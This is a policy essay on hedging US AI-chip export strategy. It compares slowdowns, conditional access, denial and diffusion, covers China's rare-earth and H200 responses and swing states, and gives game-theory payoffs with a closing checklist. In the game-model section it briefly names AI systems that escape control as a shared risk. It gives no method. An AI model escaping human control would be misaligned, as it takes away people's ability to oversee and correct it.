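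In the two-period example, a slowdown makes it less likely that the decisive moment comes before the evidence. With the original scores, reducing the chance of late evidence from one-half to one-quarter adds 0.75 points for a government following conditional access. It adds 3 points for a government that is diffusing chips and could later undo it, because that government loses more if the warning comes late. A slowdown helps most when a government has taken the fewest other precautions.

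The extra time helps only if someone uses it to learn. After a six-month pause without evaluators, officials would know no more than before, so Amodei has good reason to combine the two. The slowdown also needn't be drastic. If METR's central estimate is right, halving Anthropic's current pace would only return it to about the speed of 2024 and most of 2025.

If advanced AI is a general-purpose technology, slowing only the most advanced models would do less economic damage than slowing all AI, because hospitals and factories would still have years of work to do in adopting existing systems. It would still do some damage, since better models might be cheaper or more reliable, and companies that had borrowed heavily to build data centres would earn less from them.

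The main objection to slowing down is that rivals may not do the same. Suppose American laboratories are 12 months ahead and work at half speed for a year while Chinese laboratories continue as before. The American lead shrinks to six months. If short leads are decisive, the United States will have given up half of its protection while waiting for better evidence. Winter and Bullock raise a similar objection to restricting AI in democracies, since research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states.

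The strength of the objection depends partly on rivals' access to chips. A rival with very little computing power can't take full advantage of the leader's pause, although it can copy published methods and steal models. If Huawei really makes only 1 to 2 per cent as much computing capacity as the United States, American laboratories probably have room to slow somewhat without an agreement. They would have less room if Chinese companies were also buying or renting many American chips. A government that approved such sales while asking its own laboratories to slow down would be reducing its lead in two ways.

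An agreement with China would reduce this risk if each side could check that the other was keeping to it. Inspectors would have to know roughly how many chips each country had and whether anyone was using them for a large training run. A better count of China's computing power would therefore also show whether a joint slowdown was realistic. The United States would have to accept inspections of its own data centres. Chinese officials might also see little reason to help preserve an American lead.

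## Combining the measures and testing them against other states' responses

A hedging strategy for AI chips can start with measures that are worth taking whether AI turns out to be a superweapon or a general-purpose technology. The government then adds conditional access for partners and prepares plans to tighten or loosen the terms of access as it learns more. Other governments will respond, so officials also have to consider whether the strategy would still work after those responses.

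### Measures that help in both worlds

| Measure | Use in a superweapon world | Use in a general-purpose technology world | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights from theft | A rival can't save years of work by copying a file | Developers keep control of the models they sell | Slower work inside laboratories |
| Enforcement against smuggling | Fewer chips reach the rival | Smugglers don't undercut honest sellers | Inspectors' pay, and delays for honest buyers |
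| Capacity to test AI systems | Officials find out sooner that a model is dangerous | Hospitals and ministries find out which products work | Experts whom companies also want to hire |
| Resilience of critical systems | Water and power keep running during an AI-run cyberattack | The same backups help in storms and ordinary breakdowns | Spare equipment that mostly sits idle |
| Electricity supply | More chips can run at home | Factories and homes can use the power too | Large investments that take years |

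The case for some of these measures is stronger than for others. Backup power for hospitals would be useful even if AI progress stopped tomorrow. The value of enforcement against smuggling depends more on what AI turns out to be, because a smuggled chip does far less harm if AI is a general-purpose technology than if it is a superweapon. But conditional access depends on that enforcement, since a buyer has little reason to accept inspections if it can get the same chips from a smuggler.

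Banned chips still reach Chinese users. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* mentions that Blackwell-generation Nvidia B300s recently turned up in a data centre that China Telecom uses. Partner states can help find such leaks. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If a site imports 5,000 chips but draws only enough power for 1,000, an inspector comparing the two figures should ask where the others went.

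People who have rehearsed an AI crisis tend to ask for the same things. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on a RAND exercise about a robot insurgency, in which players prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, stronger infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. Another exercise in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series imagines that China might reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most mental tasks, before an American firm does. Its players wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether being first would give a lasting advantage. The two worlds differ on that question, and the players would have had to answer it during the crisis.

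### Plans to tighten and loosen

These measures don't determine whether the government should approve the next shipment of chips. For that decision, it needs conditional access, which seems to work best through rentals that an American company can end and sales in batches, with each new batch depending on an inspection of the last. Officials would then follow Sullivan and Feldman's procedure and write a plan for each of the worlds they think less likely.

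Policymakers who expect a general-purpose technology might have a plan for tightening that stops new shipments within 30 days if evaluators find that a rival's model can carry out months of AI research unaided. The plan would name the official who decides, the law that allows it, and the companies to call. Someone should also rehearse it to check that it doesn't need a new act of Congress, because a plan that does will fail in the first week.

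The plan for loosening matters as much, and officials are more likely to forget it. A civil servant who drops a condition takes the blame if chips leak but gets little credit if trade improves. Winter and Bullock point out that regulations tend to last longer than people expect. Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress wrote to deal with home taping and the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. A condition on chips could therefore expire after two years unless officials renew it and give their reasons.

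### Three published designs

Three strategies from 2026 also try to avoid betting on one forecast, though they protect different things.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, worry that states may take risks that lead to war if they believe the first to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. The RAND analysts draw on the steps that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. They would make the American AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, so that an attack would gain less. Their strategy does not aim to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

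Their approach gives up the chance to stop a rival from building a decisive system, but it would leave the United States less exposed if the rival succeeded. It depends mainly on whether defences can be built quickly enough. If a new AI system could find every American submarine within a month of being completed, a counter that takes five years to build wouldn't help.

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, borrows the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to correct an error. AI agents that act on their own add to the complexity, and he cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five firms already using AI had a mature way of governing such agents. Jackson concludes that a country should aim for the largest benefit over time, after subtracting the harm from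 accidents and misuse, rather than the earliest benefit.

An invented example shows how a late starter could win on this measure. Country A adopts advanced AI now, gains 100 points a year and loses 40 to accidents. Country B starts two years later and also gains 100 a year, but loses only 15 because it has better backups and oversight. A's net gain is 60 points a year and B's is 85, so B overtakes A towards the end of the seventh year. Jackson offers this reasoning for futures between abundance and catastrophe. In a superweapon world, A may have won before B starts.

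Winter and Bullock's "Radical Optionality" proposes that a government prepare to regulate AI before it does so, to protect its ability to choose later. The public pays for the preparation through taxes and goes without whatever protection early rules would have given. Winter and Bullock accept that most of the preparation would be redundant if AI progress levels off.

| Strategy | What it mainly protects | What it gives up | Where it is weakest |
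|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Rideout | Peace, and continued American development | Trying to win the race or slow it | Weapons that improve faster than defences |
| Jackson's resilience strategy | The benefits of AI after accidents and misuse | Some money and speed in adopting AI | A contest that an early lead decides |
| Radical Optionality | The ability to regulate well later | Early rules, and a lot of public money | A danger that arrives before the capacity does |

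The differences are easier to see in a single decision, such as whether to let AI agents help run a power grid in 2027. Jackson's reasoning implies that the operator should first make sure people can run the grid without the agents. Frelinger and Mueller's implies putting more weight on whether the grid could survive an enemy's attack. Winter and Bullock's implies allowing the agents but giving the regulator engineers who understand them and the power to order them shut off. A government could take all these measures and still not know how Beijing would react to its chip policy.

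### How China has responded

A model that runs a strategy through thousands of futures may still assume that other governments won't react to it. But a government that loses access to chips can build factories, block exports of its own or court the supplier's partners. Leaving out these responses tends to favour harsh measures, because the test includes a rival's losses but not what the rival does next.

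China's strongest reply so far has involved rare earths, 17 metals used in small amounts in cars, aircraft and weapons. In 2024 China mined 60 per cent of those used in magnets and produced 91 per cent of the refined output, according to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026).

In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, China began to control exports of seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Lewis Jackson's *US gets rare earth reprieve from China, but not rollback* (Reuters, 2025) reports that shortages forced carmakers to stop production at some plants within weeks. Later that year, the United States extended its own export controls to subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies. China responded in October with much wider restrictions, though Tan attributes them partly to American tariffs. According to Tom's Hardware's *China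 suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025), they covered any technology in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the value.

Both governments then suspended their latest measures for a year, though China's April controls stayed in place. The main result of the American subsidiary rule was that Washington traded it away for minerals within weeks, which an analyst would have missed by judging the rule on the number of chips it kept from China.

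The same thing could happen to the November 2026 rule on remote access. China's Ministry of Commerce threatened countermeasures the day after Washington announced it, according to the state newspaper Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later, China nevertheless extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The extension lasts only until 27 January 2027, and exporters still need licences, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the separate pause on the October 2025 controls ends on 10 January. China has held back for now without giving up the threat.

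Washington could respond by adding rare-earth stockpiles and non-Chinese refineries to the measures that help whether advanced AI is a superweapon or a general-purpose technology. Chipmakers also need rare-earth magnets, so a cut-off could reduce the supply of the chips that Washington is trying to control.

### What China did with the H200 offer

China had barred its largest technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips before President Trump offered the H200 in December 2025. It was then slow to let H200s in, partly to protect its own chipmakers. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that officials also saw a cybersecurity risk.

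By July 2026 Chinese laboratories were so short of computing power that Beijing slightly eased its limits on buying Nvidia's H200 chips. Companies had to say how many they wanted and why. Asianet Newsable's *China Could Reportedly Let BABA, ByteDance, DeepSeek Buy NVDA H200 Chips* reports that officials were considering allowing fewer than 200,000 in total, less than half of what companies had requested. Buyers could use them only to train models on public data. Officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese chips for inference.

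According to Goel in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*, several companies received about 10,000 chips, a tenth of the maximum that Washington had cleared for each. Beijing wanted companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. Analysts consulted by Feng (2026) in *Game-changer?* saw the chips as a temporary fix for the shortage of training chips, with self-sufficiency still the aim.

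In effect, Beijing has set up a conditional access policy. It admits American chips for training but reserves inference for Huawei and other Chinese makers. Training is the use that would worry Washington most if advanced AI were a superweapon, while inference might have earned American chipmakers steady revenue and kept Chinese customers dependent on them. If Beijing can maintain this division, the United States takes on the main risk of selling to China and gets little of the commercial benefit. So far, the number of chips involved is small enough to limit the harm.

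China's behaviour also complicates the argument that denial drives it towards self-sufficiency. Beijing kept protecting its chipmakers after Washington offered to sell hundreds of thousands of chips, so relaxing the controls didn't remove its motive. But the offer came after three years of controls, which may have strengthened that motive.

### What swing states gain from both sides

Partner states have their own reasons not to commit. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, studies South Korea, Singapore and India as "technological swing states", which have real technical ability and room to deal with both powers. A government that commits early may be tied to the losing technology, or to rules that its other trading partners don't accept. Tran describes how a state can avoid this by delaying, aligning with one side on only some matters, or acting as a go-between.

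For chips, delay might mean renting computing power for two years before deciding whose data centre to build. Partial alignment might mean following American security rules at one site while keeping Chinese equipment in the phone network. Either way, the state can ask both suppliers for better terms, and neither can shut down everything at once.

Acting as a go-between could help the supplier. Tran argues that the great powers can't credibly verify each other's AI capabilities or promises, which creates an opening for states with trusted institutions. A Singaporean auditor might be able to count chips in a data centre where the host would refuse an American inspector. The auditor would have to show that it reports unfavourable findings, since Singapore also earns money from the trade.

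Washington has sometimes taken the opposite approach. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a May 2025 warning that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "risks violating" American export rules. The Vanguard USA reports that under the November 2026 rule, the Commerce Department may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Such threats make dealing with both sides riskier, but they also give countries like Malaysia a reason to want a second supplier. Conditions limited to the security of American chips require much less of a swing state than removing all Chinese equipment would, so more states are likely to accept and keep to them.

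### Game models of the race

Game theory can be used to study these reactions, because each player's best move depends on what the other does. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as two players. The simplest version is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting against the other even though both would gain from cooperating. These invented scores, with the American one first, have that structure.

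| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **The United States sabotages** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets 4 by sabotaging and 3 by cooperating. If China sabotages, the United States gets 2 by sabotaging and 1 by cooperating. Sabotage is better in both cases, and China faces the same choice, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3 by cooperating. Root's main result is also that mutual sabotage is the equilibrium, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

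Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising, because players who expect to meet again can often sustain cooperation by punishing betrayal. One possible explanation is that the threat of punishment deters less if a breakthrough might end the contest before the victim can retaliate.

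Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes risks that build up for both sides, such as misuse or AI systems that escape control. In the invented table, suppose each act of sabotage adds a danger that takes 1.5 points from each country. Cooperation is then better whatever the rival does. Against a cooperative rival, sabotage now brings 2.5 points instead of 4, while cooperating still brings 3. Against a rival that sabotages, cooperating brings −0.5 and sabotage brings −1. Any shared loss above one point per act would have the same effect.

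These models' results follow from assumed payoffs, so they can't be used to estimate how likely sabotage is. But they show how a chip strategy can make things worse by convincing a rival that it is about to lose. *Superintelligence Strategy* would rely on the threat of sabotage to keep both sides from racing. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* instead proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Conditional access fits the second approach a little better, because a rival that still rents some chips could lose that access, and so has more reason to hold back than it would under total denial.

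### The scores after a rival responds

In the original invented scores, conditional access scored 75 points in the general-purpose technology world, assuming most partners would accept its terms. Suppose a rival's domestic chips become good and plentiful enough that some partners refuse, and the score falls to 60. The other scores stay the same, and p is again the probability of a superweapon world.

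| Conditional access | Before the rival's chips arrive | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 75 − 20p | 60 − 5p |
| Beats diffusion when | p is above 0.25 | p is above 0.40 |
| Beats denial when | p is below 0.70 | p is below about 0.57 |
| Expected value if p is 0.4 | 67 | 58 |

The range of p in which conditional access is the best option has shrunk from 45 percentage points to about 17. Before, an official who puts p at 0.3 and a colleague who puts it at 0.65 could both accept conditional access. Now he would choose diffusion and she would choose denial, so they would again have to argue about p.

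This may underrate conditional access, because new competition would also hurt the other strategies. If diffusion and denial each lost 10 points in the general-purpose technology world, conditional access would lead between about 0.31 and 0.67.

Retaliation could matter more than competition. Suppose China responds to full denial by cutting off minerals, lowering that policy's score by 10 points in both worlds, but tolerates conditional access. On the reworked scores, conditional access would then lead from 0.40 to about 0.86. If China punished both policies equally, that range would be only 0.53 to 0.57. The November 2026 threat was over a licence requirement for rentals, not a total ban, so American officials shouldn't assume that China will tolerate conditional access.

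### Half-measures

Critics of conditional access can argue that it may combine the faults of both extremes. The restrictions could push a rival to build its own chips, while the chips it still obtains could let it catch up in the meantime, so the supplier would lose both its market and its lead.

If conditional access scores 60 points in the general-purpose technology world and leaks cut its score to 30 in the superweapon world, it never has the highest expected value, because it beats diffusion only when p is above 0.6 and denial only when p is below a third. A government that chose at random, with a 60 per cent chance of denial and a 40 per cent chance of diffusion, would average 60 points in the general-purpose technology world and 46 in the superweapon world. Conditional access therefore needs at least 46 points in the superweapon world to be worth choosing on expected value, up from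 28 before the rival's chips arrived.

The objection is right about some measures but not others. Partial enforcement against smuggling still helps, because a customs service that stops a tenth of the smuggled servers keeps those servers from the rival. Partial resilience also helps, since backup generators in half the hospitals protect the patients there. A government can start small with these measures and add to them.

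Other measures do little until they are nearly complete. Guarding nine of the ten copies of a model's weights doesn't help if a thief takes the tenth. A ban on large rentals of computing power in Malaysia achieves little if the same customer can rent in Texas instead, and limits on sales of chipmaking machines fail if one capable supplier keeps selling them. A government should fund such measures fully or spend the money elsewhere.

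Limits on the number of chips have some of both features. Suppose building a decisive system takes 100,000 chips running for a year, the leader will finish in 12 months, and the rival has 70,000 chips of its own.

| Chips that leak to the rival | Time the rival needs |
|---|---|
| 60,000 | 9.2 months |
| 40,000 | 10.9 months |
| 20,000 | 13.3 months |

Cutting the leak from 60,000 chips to 40,000 delays the rival by nearly two months, but the rival still finishes first. Cutting another 20,000 puts the leader ahead. If advanced AI is a superweapon, nearly all the benefit comes from the second cut, although both may cost the same. If it is a general-purpose technology, there is no finish line, and the two cuts would matter about equally.

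Nobody knows these numbers for a real decisive system, so a cap is easier to defend as a way to slow a rival, or to limit how many copies of a model the rival can run, than as a way to protect the lead.

China's treatment of the H200 suggests that much of the push toward self-sufficiency has already happened. If Beijing will build up its own chipmakers whatever Washington offers, milder conditions on Malaysia or Brazil won't stop it, and stricter ones may not speed it up much. This weakens the self-sufficiency half of the objection but not the half about leaks.

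### Offers that nobody believes

A conditional offer promises that access will continue if the buyer keeps to the terms and end if the buyer doesn't. American policy since January 2025 has made the promise of continued access less credible. The government dropped the AI Diffusion Rule within four months, suspended its controls on Chinese-owned subsidiaries soon after introducing them, and offered China the H200 chip before restricting large rentals.

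Outsiders can see disagreement behind these changes. WilmerHale, an American law firm, thinks the announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule suggests a split over whether to issue it. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, the Chinese academic Chen Hong blames domestic pressure and power struggles between departments. Global Times is a state newspaper with an interest in reporting such disagreement, but WilmerHale has no such interest.

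Suppose a Gulf company values American chips at 100 points but has to spend 20 on guards, audits and separate buildings to qualify for them. It could instead buy Chinese chips worth 60 points with no conditions. Let q be the chance that Washington keeps its word, and assume the company gets nothing if it doesn't. The American offer is then worth 100q − 20, which beats 60 only if q is above 80 per cent. If the Chinese chips were worth 30 points, q would only have to be above 50 per cent. The United States could therefore be unreliable and still attract buyers while it had no serious competitor, but it has to be more reliable to attract them as Chinese chips improve.

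This is a good objection to the way the United States has changed its rules, but not to changing them at all. A company can plan for a halt in new shipments if it knows in advance which event would trigger one, but not if the decision depends on who wins an argument in Washington. The government could promise to leave delivered chips alone unless the buyer commits a listed breach, and keep its discretion over future batches. It could also write the terms into contracts that provide for compensation, or into legislation, although a law that is hard to repeal is also hard to tighten in an emergency.

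China has a similar problem. Extending its mineral waivers two months at a time keeps pressure on American manufacturers but also gives them a reason to pay more for supplies from elsewhere.

### A checklist for a claimed hedge

| Question | Visible sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Does it prevent a particular loss? | Its supporters call it balanced but can't name the loss |
| Is it large enough to work? | Officials count the chips they have refused and never estimate how many the rival has or needs |
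| Can the government still act after delivery? | The only penalty is to refuse another shipment, and the buyer doesn't need one |
| Can someone act in time? | Nobody can name the official who decides or the law that allows it |
| Does it survive a response? | The plan has no entry for minerals, sabotage or a rival's new chips |
| Do partners gain enough to keep to it? | They sign the agreement and then build their next data centre with another supplier's chips |
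| Do buyers believe the offer? | They stockpile chips, or demand payment in advance for a change of rules |
| Can the terms loosen as well as tighten? | Officials keep adding conditions and have never let one expire |
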